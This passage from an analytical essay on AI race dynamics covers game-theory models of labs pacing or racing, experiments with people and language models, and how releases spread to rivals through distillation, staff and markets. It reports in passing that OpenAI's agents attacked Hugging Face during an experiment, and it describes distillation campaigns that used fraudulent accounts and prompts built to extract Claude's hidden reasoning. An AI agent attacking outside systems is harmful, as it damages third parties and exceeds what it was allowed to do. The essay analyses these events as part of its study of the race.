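| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10.00 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Either |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Either |
| 0.25 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing, but not racing |

At a hazard of 0.15, both firms would be a third better off if they both paced themselves, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. The range of hazards where this happens widens as a firm can take more business from its rival. If $\alpha$ were 0.6 and $\beta$ were 0.4, the figures for pacing and racing would be unchanged, but racing would remain stable up to a hazard of 0.30.

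Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If $g$ rises to 0.75, pacing is worth 10 and matches racing at a hazard of only 0.05, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. But if the technology is already far ahead of safety research, a leader may prefer to race forever, since safety would take too long to catch up. So an agreement that would have worked early may not appeal to the firms later.

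The harm that hidden progress does to an agreement depends on the hazard. With the invented numbers above and a hazard of 0.11, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms keep pacing only if they learn of each other's progress within about eight months. At a hazard of 0.15, they would keep pacing even with a four-year delay. Labs now use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so on these numbers secrecy would end an agreement only if pacing was already barely worthwhile.

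That is probably too reassuring. Fudenberg and Koh assume steady progress, but a few hidden months would be worth much more if AI research were accelerating. They also assume that a model poses no danger until a firm deploys it, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an experiment. To remedy the secrecy, they suggest letting outside evaluators work inside the labs and report on unreleased models.

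### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In Gan's main case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set every lab's research share for their joint benefit, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. Labs would then put 0.06 percent of their computing power into making models more capable, which is close to a pause in which safety research continues and the stock of chips keeps growing.

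The gap is so large because a racing lab demands much more safety in return for a month's delay. With $N$ labs, it accepts another month only if the delay would reduce the total hazard by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps a lab win, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, $\kappa$ of 0.075 and $\pi$ of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent. Labs acting together would accept the month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points come from each lab counting only its own third of the danger, and the other 7.5 come from competition for the prize.

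Gan's formulas also show what a lab would gain or lose by slowing down alone. In the table below, a lab that survives without winning the prize keeps a value of 1, and the prize is worth 3.

| Who slows to the common rule's pace | Chance of catastrophe | Value to a lab that slows | Value to a lab that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One lab | 57% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| All three | 6% | 1.6 | – |

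A lab that slows alone raises everyone's chance of survival from 25 to 43 percent, but its own chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected value drops by roughly a fifth, while each rival's doubles. If all three labs slowed together, each would more than triple its expected value. But Gan finds that each would then gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

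That makes Gan's race much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger is far above the level at which Fudenberg and Koh's firms can restrain each other. One important reason is that each of Gan's labs chooses a research share once and keeps it, so a lab that breaks a pledge needn't worry that the others will see it and speed up in reply. Real labs do have to worry about that, so Gan probably understates how well an agreement could work between labs that watch each other closely.

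None of these results is evidence that labs are racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted $\kappa$ to an assumed research share of one half. Gan thus assumed the racing speed and attributed whatever the other motives couldn't explain to competition for the prize. If real labs put half their computing power into research for some other reason, such as optimism about future sales, the same method would still attribute their speed to the race.

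The results also depend on the starting assumptions. Removing competition for the prize while each lab still counts only its own share of the danger closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count the whole danger from their own research, removing the competition closes only the last 39 percent. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ would make labs choose the assumed research share.

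Gan also disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what better safety research would do. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, because less danger remains and a month's delay reduces it by less. This cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit in most of the cases Gan tried. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint more attractive, because firms that keep pace with it can move faster too. The results differ because safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model sets a speed at which labs can advance without danger, while in Gan's it only makes every speed somewhat less dangerous, so labs may use part of the improvement to go faster.

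In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the labs to the pace set by the common rule. If every lab published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each would also bear all the danger its research created, since every discovery would advance its own models along with everyone else's. In practice, labs would publish late and hold back their best ideas, and published work would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

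### People and language models in a laboratory race

All these models assume that labs work out their interests and follow them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

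A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the prize if tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

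Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one.

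The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were further behind were more likely to take a risk, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their rival played safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to take another risk.

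Some of this may be good strategy rather than fear. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe can expect 59 points. A single unsafe move is enough to win, and it raises the expected total to about 99 even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Making an unsafe move every round lowers the expected total to about 12. So a player who is ahead has little reason to take further risks, while a player who is behind has to take a risk to win.

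The experiment is useful evidence that people can respond to a rival's risk-taking even when they could respond to the danger itself. It's much weaker evidence that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group playing alone, we can't tell how often people would have chosen the faster, better-paid option anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the pattern doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

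The experiment also limited the danger to the risk-taker's own winnings, whereas a lab that causes a disaster may destroy its rivals as well. It therefore can't show whether people would restrain themselves to avoid a shared catastrophe, which is what the models of coordination are about.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it, and it compares the models with their original data on people, so it isn't an independent check of the first experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and they responded to rivals differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading.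 This pattern reversed when the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to gamble.

It isn't clear that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one further model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. That model is small, and the others may have done better. Still, the results are exploratory, and the wide differences between models are a good reason not to use any of them as a stand-in for the people who run AI labs.

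## How a better model from one lab reaches its rivals

One lab's better model can speed up or slow down a rival. The rival may learn from the model, use it as a tool, lose customers to it, or find money and chips easier or harder to get. Some of these effects occur within a day and others take years, and several can occur even if the lab never lets the public use the model.

### Learning what works

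The simplest thing a rival can learn is that an approach works. Suppose a lab divides forty researchers equally among four ideas for improving its models. When another lab shows that one of the ideas works, the first lab can move all forty researchers to it, quadrupling the effort on it at no extra cost. It won't progress four times as fast, because some experiments have to happen in order. It also gains less if most of its researchers already favoured the right idea, as may have been true of DeepSeek before OpenAI released o1.

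If a lab withholds a model but announces convincing results on difficult tests, its rivals still learn that such results are possible. The effect is easy to overestimate, though, because labs with similar ideas and chips may reach the same results independently.

A published method saves a rival more work, because the rival doesn't have to figure out the details. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download the trained numbers that make up the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a later peer-reviewed estimate that R1's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results, used only about $294,000 of computing. Training the base model cost another $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Some analysts doubt DeepSeek's cost claims,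 but if the claims are even roughly right, other labs learned that adding reasoning to a good base model was cheap.

Published knowledge can also help the leading labs. A reader commenting on Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* pointed out that Chinese developers often publish their methods, which Anthropic can use to improve its own products. A lab can prevent this by keeping its methods secret, whether or not it releases the model.

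A lab has less control over what departing staff know. A researcher who moves to a rival may know things that were never published, such as which experiments failed. A confidentiality agreement can deter them from handing over code, but it can't make them forget those results. It's hard to measure how much time this knowledge saves the rival, since neither lab is likely to reveal what the researcher knew. Keeping a model private doesn't prevent this, because staff know about unreleased models too.

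Outsiders can also study a released model by using it. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, testers found that it produced 32.9 tokens a second, about half the speed of the leading American models. It also used about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median. A competitor can learn from such measurements what it has to beat and where the model is weak, but little about how Moonshot trained it.

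### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, passes on much more. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A lab that does it with a competitor's model gets some of the benefit of research it didn't pay for.

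In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

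Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and happened to release a new Claude model during it. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. This is unusually direct evidence that a release changed a rival's behaviour. But MiniMax still had to select the answers, train on them and test the result, so any improvement in its own model must have come later.

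According to the Interconnects article, written by someone who worked on an open model called Olmo 3, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. The other two labs' exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, would come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve a model noticeably. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens of example answers at the equivalent stage of training. However, training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. The article concludes that distillation was useful to the Chinese labs but not crucial, and that its effect would be hard to express as a number of months.

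Distillation is also less useful for teaching a model to carry out long tasks. Taboga explains this with a simple formula. If a student model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that it departs at least once in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. Once it makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but the lab has to run the model a great many times, which takes a lot of computing power.

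A lab can still use distillation to give its model a better start and then do the reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The Interconnects author doubted that DeepSeek had used Claude this way in a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts.

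The campaigns grew over the following months. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total for all three labs in Anthropic's February report. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) explains that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to every request. Labs usually hide this reasoning from customers, and it is especially valuable for training because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out.

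In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and claimed that it made their development times "significantly shorter", but gave no figure for the time saved. They also got at least one date wrong. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and its base model, V3, but both came out more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with the agencies' account.

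Anthropic isn't neutral either. It competes with these labs, and it used the February findings to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. It is well placed to count the requests it received, but it can't see how the answers affected another lab's model. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

### Whether labs can stop distillation

The labs have since made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new safeguards reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attempts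 to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Each company tested its own defences, and both had reason to publish favourable results. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic admits it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new safeguards, and that it expects a permanent contest in which each side keeps adapting to the other.

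Blocking distillers from one model may also just send them to another. When the Chinese lab Zhipu found Claude Fable 5 too well protected, it reportedly switched to an older Claude and another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report from anonymous sources that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm that report.

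If Anthropic had kept a model private, a lab wanting to copy it would probably have copied the next best one, so the release speeds that lab up only by the difference between the two. Suppose distilling Claude saves a lab four months and distilling GPT saves it three. Claude's release then speeds that lab up by one month. A lab far ahead of every other therefore speeds up its rivals more through distillation than a lab with several equals does.

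Distillation also helps followers catch up much more than it helps leaders advance. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese documents, points out that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. OpenAI has little to gain from copying a Claude model that is about as good as its own. Distillation could still speed up progress at the frontier indirectly, if leaders work faster because their followers are closer.

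### Rivals' engineers as users

A rival's engineers can benefit from a better model by using it in their work, even if the rival doesn't train on its outputs. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training systems and to research new model designs. The American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its software. Google's engineers also use Anthropic's coding tools, so this happens between American labs too.

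How much a rival's better model helps a lab depends on the tools the lab already has. Suppose a research project would take ten months without AI, including four months of programming. If the lab's own AI tool cuts the programming to two and a half months, the project takes eight and a half. If a rival then releases a tool that cuts the programming to two months, the project takes eight. The release saves the lab only half a month, even though the new tool halves the programming time compared with working without AI. A lab with no good tool of its own would save two months.

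This benefit begins as soon as engineers get access to the model, and it will grow if AI takes over more of the research. A lab can prevent it completely by withholding the model, but barring competitors while selling to everyone else is harder. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, but MiniMax and Alibaba got access to Claude despite Anthropic's rules.

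### Lost customers and prestige

A release can also make a rival hurry even if the rival learns nothing from it. How much the rival hurries depends partly on how easily customers can switch providers. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of models through one connection. The average account used more than five models, and 70 percent of accounts used at least two providers. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI usage, and it probably attracts technically skilled customers who switch more readily than most.

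Other customers stay with one provider because their software, security settings and staff habits depend on it. Even on OpenRouter, customers in mid-2025 sent about 80 percent of their traffic to closed models, whose weights aren't public, although open models performed about 90 percent as well at a sixth of the price. But Taboga estimates that the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. These labs' weekly usage still nearly tripled over those six months, because total traffic grew so fast. How much pressure a lab in that position feels depends on whether its investors care about its market share or its usage.

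A lab can lose its reputation for having the best model on the day a rival publishes better test results, even if the rival's model isn't for sale and no customers switch. Withholding a better model therefore protects rivals' sales, but not their reputations unless the lab also says nothing about the model.

A lab under this pressure can bring a release forward or cut its prices within days, but it can't speed up its research much in that time. Faster research requires moving chips and people from other work or raising more money, which a lab will do only if it thinks the effort will be worthwhile.

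### Why a close rival speeds up and a distant one may give up

Economists have studied this choice in models of patent races. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed that even a tiny lead can end a race. If both firms can see each other's progress and the follower has no way to jump ahead, the leader can match anything the follower does. The follower then drops out rather than spend money with no chance of winning. It stays in the race if it could overtake the leader, perhaps through a lucky discovery or because the leader would notice its extra effort too late.

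Christopher Harris and John Vickers got a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), in which two firms take turns to advance towards a finishing line. When one firm's advantage is large enough, the other gives up and the leader continues much as if it were alone. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck, so the follower always has some chance and both firms keep going. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them shrinks.

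An example with invented numbers shows how the same advance can have opposite effects depending on the rival. Suppose the first lab to reach some goal wins a prize worth 100, and every three months of lead doubles a lab's odds of beating its rival. A lab can spend 10 to gain three months. Lab A then makes an advance worth six months. In one race, its rival is B, which was six months ahead of A before the advance, and in a separate race, its rival is C, which was six months behind.

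| Rival's position | Chance of winning at normal speed | Chance if it hurries | Value of hurrying | Does it hurry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B before the advance, 6 months ahead | 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | No |
| B after the advance, level | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | Yes |
| C before the advance, 6 months behind | 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | Yes |
| C after the advance, 12 months behind | 5.9% | 11.1% | 5.2 | No |

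A's advance makes B start hurrying and C stop. The example holds A's own effort fixed, but it suggests that a lab puts the most pressure on a rival by catching up with it, and that pulling further ahead of a rival that is already behind can reduce the pressure. Discussions of race dynamics usually leave out this distinction.

The result depends on how much a lead matters. With the value Gan chose for his model, a lab needs more than nine months of extra lead to double its odds, and gaining three months is worth only 4.8 to 5.6 at all four positions in the table. That is less than the 10 a rival would have to give up to hurry, so neither rival would ever hurry, whether or not A advanced.

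The AI market also differs from a patent race because a lab can earn a great deal without coming first, as Anthropic has. A lab that falls behind therefore has more reason to continue than C does. It can also catch up more cheaply by copying the leader's methods. So a release could discourage a distant rival by extending the leader's advantage, but also encourage it by revealing methods it can copy.

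*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four colleagues, extends the argument to whole industries. They found their upside-down U by comparing the strength of competition in each industry with British companies' patents between 1973 and 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

Their explanation again depends on the gap between firms. Stronger competition reduces what two level firms earn by staying level, so each has more reason to get ahead. It also reduces what a firm that is behind would earn by catching up, so that firm has less reason to try. If competition is weak, level firms have little reason to get ahead, so most industries contain close rivals, and more competition makes them innovate faster. If competition is already fierce, one firm soon gets ahead, so more industries contain a firm that is behind, and further competition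 discourages it from innovating.

A later study of American companies by Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation, so the upside-down U isn't a general law. It is also hard to place AI labs on the curve. Aghion and colleagues measured competition by how thin profit margins were. By that measure, Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 would put it beyond even perfect competition, but the loss reflects heavy spending on research and chips at least as much as pressure on prices. The gap between labs is a better guide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that the theory predicts each will speed up in response to the others' advances, while Meta and xAI might speed up or slow down.

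### Open-weight models

Releasing an open-weight model spreads the most knowledge but can also reduce the reward for being ahead. Competitors can run the model as often as they like, and the developer can't ban their accounts. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Training a student model to match these probabilities is distillation in its original, technical sense, which isn't possible through ordinary paid access, according to Interconnects. Even OpenAI's small open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b, is on the American agencies' list of models that Moonshot used.

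A free model also limits what anyone can charge for a slightly better one. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* analyzes this for a single lab that sells a closed model. Customers will pay at most the difference in value between the lab's model and the best free one. Suppose a customer values the free model at $1 a day, the lab's current model at $3 and a planned upgrade at $4. The lab can charge $2 now and $3 after upgrading, so the upgrade earns it an extra $1 a day from each customer.

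If the free model improves until it is worth $2, the lab can charge only $1 now and $2 after upgrading. It earns less, but the upgrade still adds $1. If the free model becomes worth $3.50, the lab can charge nothing now and 50 cents after upgrading, so the upgrade adds only 50 cents. A better free model therefore either leaves the reward for upgrading unchanged or reduces it.

The article lists several things its calculation leaves out, and at least one could reverse the conclusion. A free model may make a closed one cheaper to develop. Suppose the upgrade would originally have earned a dollar per customer per day and cost the equivalent of 80 cents, for a profit of 20 cents. If the free model cuts the reward to 50 cents and the cost to 20, the profit rises to 30 cents. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a lab whose current model suddenly earns nothing will have to upgrade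 quickly or close.

Free models haven't cut closed labs' income as much as this arithmetic suggests. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model. Yet usage of the four American labs' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold over the next eighteen months. Taboga explains this by saying that customers buy a service, which includes reliable computing, technical support and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, as well as the model. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

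Gan's finding that complete openness would slow every lab depends on every lab publishing, so it is little evidence about the effect of one open release. When only one lab publishes, the others learn from its work, keep their own secret, and can still hope to lead.

### Money, chips and staff

A release can also change how much money rivals have to spend. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, and some of his figures are below. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public shares, so for them he used futures (bets on their later price) from cryptocurrency exchanges.

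| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Anthropic futures | – | −1.8% |
| OpenAI futures | – | −5.0% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but the losses fell on different companies. R1 appeared to show that good AI needed far fewer chips than investors had assumed, so Nvidia lost the most. Kimi K3 was priced much closer to other leading models, and Taboga thinks investors saw it as another strong competitor. Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese labs that mainly sell models, fell the most. Alibaba, which has many other businesses, fell only 0.7 percent.

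Taboga calls this evidence descriptive and doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures prices may also be unreliable, because few people trade them. Still, a 35 percent fall makes it more expensive for a lab to raise money by selling shares. If Kimi K3 caused even part of Zhipu's fall, it probably made keeping up harder for Zhipu.

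But share prices over a few days are a poor guide to later investment. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, even though R1 was expected to reduce the need for Nvidia's chips. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. R1 may not have caused the growth, though, because demand was already rising.

Borri and colleagues found a more positive reaction to releases by leading labs between January 2024 and April 2026. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI usage. Over the five days around a release, the highest-ranked companies gained 1.7 percent more than the lowest-ranked. Adjusting for other influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9 percent, which was only weakly significant. This suggests that releases make investors more hopeful about AI, but not necessarily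 about rival labs. Retail was the highest-ranked industry, so some of the companies that gained may use AI rather than build it.

A release may attract more money to the industry and still leave a rival with less than before. Suppose investors are giving two labs $50 million each. After one releases an impressive model, they raise the total to $130 million but give that lab 70 percent. The other lab's funding falls to $39 million. At that split, it would gain only if the total rose above about $167 million.

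The supply of chips and researchers can't grow quickly, so a lab that raises money after a successful release can leave its rivals with fewer of both by ordering chips they wanted and hiring their staff. Over several years, though, higher demand leads manufacturers to build more chip factories, which benefits every lab. A successful release can also slow the lab that made it, because chips used to serve new customers aren't available for research.

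### Which channels a lab could close

Withholding a model closes some of these channels completely but barely affects others. In the table, the one-day delay for distillation comes from direct observation, and the other delays are rough estimates.

| Channel | Likely effect on rivals' speed | Delay | Does withholding public release close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that an approach works | Faster | Days to learn, months to reproduce | Only if the lab also keeps the result secret |
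| Published methods | Faster | Weeks to months | No, the lab must also stop publishing |
| Departing staff | Faster | Months | No |
| Study of the public model | Slightly faster | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Distillation | Faster for followers, little change for equals | One day to start, weeks or months to benefit | Yes for that model, but rivals can copy another |
| Use by rivals' engineers | Faster, especially for labs with weaker tools | Days | Yes |
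| Lost customers | Faster for close rivals, possibly slower for distant ones | Days for release dates, months for research | Yes |
| Lost prestige | Probably the same as for lost customers | Days for release dates, months for research | Only if the lab doesn't announce the model |
| More investment in the whole industry | Faster | Months to years | Partly, since an announcement can also attract investors |
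| Competition for money, chips and staff | Slower | Weeks to months | Partly, for the same reason |
| Open weights | Faster through knowledge, possibly slower through lower rewards | Days for access, months for research | Yes, and so does releasing only a closed model |

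## How to tell a real race from perceived pressure

Most of these channels would leave the same public record, in which several labs release better models within weeks of one another. A genuine race or a common cause would leave that record too. At least five explanations could account for labs that all move fast, and more than one may be true at once:

1. The labs are in a contest for a prize, and a lab that arrives late loses a lot for good.
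2. They are competing for customers, who switch to whichever model is better or cheaper at the moment.
3. They believe they are in a contest for a prize but are mistaken, because late arrivals would lose little or because their rivals are much further behind than they think.
4. A common cause, such as cheaper chips, is speeding them all up.
5. They are learning from one another's work without trying to beat one another, so there is spillover but no rivalry.

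For labs that are close together, the explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Release timing | Research budget | Testing time | A rival stumbles | News that a rival is further behind than thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for a prize | Loosely tied to rivals' releases, since a lab may hide its progress | Rises when a rival advances | Shorter | Less effort | Less effort |
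| Competition for customers | Soon after rivals' releases | Rises if customers keep leaving | Shorter before a launch | Less hurry to release or cut prices | Little change, unless the rival's next product will be worse |
| Mistaken belief in a contest | Loosely tied to rivals' releases, since a lab may hide its progress | Rises when a rival advances | Shorter | Less effort | Less effort |
| Common cause | Bunched after the shared event, in no fixed order | Rises at every lab, even those without close rivals | No change | No change | No change |
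| Spillover without rivalry | Months after a rival reveals a method | Moves to the new method, and the total may rise or fall | No change | Same effort, but slower progress later because there is less to copy | No change |

The predictions are less reliable for labs that are far apart. In the older patent-race models, a follower gives up when the gap is too wide, so a setback for the leader could make the follower try harder again. Economists also disagree about what followers do. Doraszelski modelled firms whose past research keeps helping them in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), and found that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries harder to catch up.

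### Why behaviour isn't enough

The rows for a real race and a mistaken one are identical because people act on what they believe. A passenger running for a train looks the same whether the train is about to leave or was cancelled an hour ago. You could find out whether running was worthwhile by checking what happened to the people who missed the train, since they may have caught another five minutes later. You could find out whether fear of missing it made people run by announcing that the train was late and seeing who slowed down.

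Both kinds of evidence would help show whether AI labs are in a real race. If labs that arrive late suffer large losses that last for years, there is a real prize for being early. If they lose customers for a few months and then win them back, this is ordinary competition. And if a lab slows down when it learns that a rival is further behind than it thought, at least part of its speed came from overestimating that rival.

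A lab could slow down on such news whether or not the prize is real, so neither kind of evidence is enough alone. If a lab slows down and late arrivals lose little, the race was only perceived. If it slows down and late arrivals lose a lot, the race is real, but the lab was moving faster than it needed to.

A lab that doesn't slow down is harder to interpret. It may never have been responding to its rival, or it may have been too committed to stop, as the United States was when it kept building missiles after learning there was no missile gap.

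### Traps in the public record

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, but models take months to build, so Fable 5.2 could have affected at most the release date. The timing could also be a coincidence. Amar Ujala counted 44 models from four companies by 18 November, or about one a week. If each company released a quarter of them on random days, the chance that another company would release a model within eight days of any given launch would be 56 percent. At the faster rate of October and November, it would be 82 percent. Flagship models come out less often, so coincidence is a weaker explanation for them. To rule out coincidence in this case, a researcher would need to see OpenAI's release plan from before 9 November.

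Labs also buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. This matters because, according to *The simple economics of research portfolios*, scientists of similar ability who work on similar projects should often succeed at about the same time, even if there are only a few of them. The paper adds that historians of science seldom record the failures. DeepSeek became famous for following o1 within four months, but labs that tried the same thing and failed attracted much less attention, so counting only the successes makes rivals seem to respond very quickly.

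Because the delay between developing a model and releasing it varies, the first lab to reach a capability may not be the first to release it. Suppose lab A reaches a capability in January and releases it in May, while lab B reaches it in March and releases it in April. To the public, A seems to be responding to B, although A had the capability two months earlier.

Executives' statements don't solve these problems, because executives can make them without giving anything up. Better evidence comes from documents written to get a decision made, such as a request to move chips to a project because of a rival's result, or a revised testing schedule that explains the change. Labs rarely publish these documents.

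### What scientists lose by coming second

Economists have faced the same problems in other fields, sometimes with much better data. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) measured what scientists lose when another team beats them to a result in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require scientists to upload each structure before publication to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If two teams upload the same structure before either paper is public, both must have finished the work independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

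Publishing first in structural biology brings a real gain, but far from all the credit. The team that published second received 21 percent fewer citations, or 44 percent of the two teams' total, and was 20 percent less likely to get into a top-ten journal. This comparison would be misleading if better teams usually published first, but Hill and Stein found the winner very hard to predict and adjusted for the differences they could see.

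Hill and Stein then asked 915 structural biologists what they expected to happen:

| | What scientists expected | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit a paper | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if that happens | 66% | 85% |
| Loss of citations if that happens | 59% | 21% |

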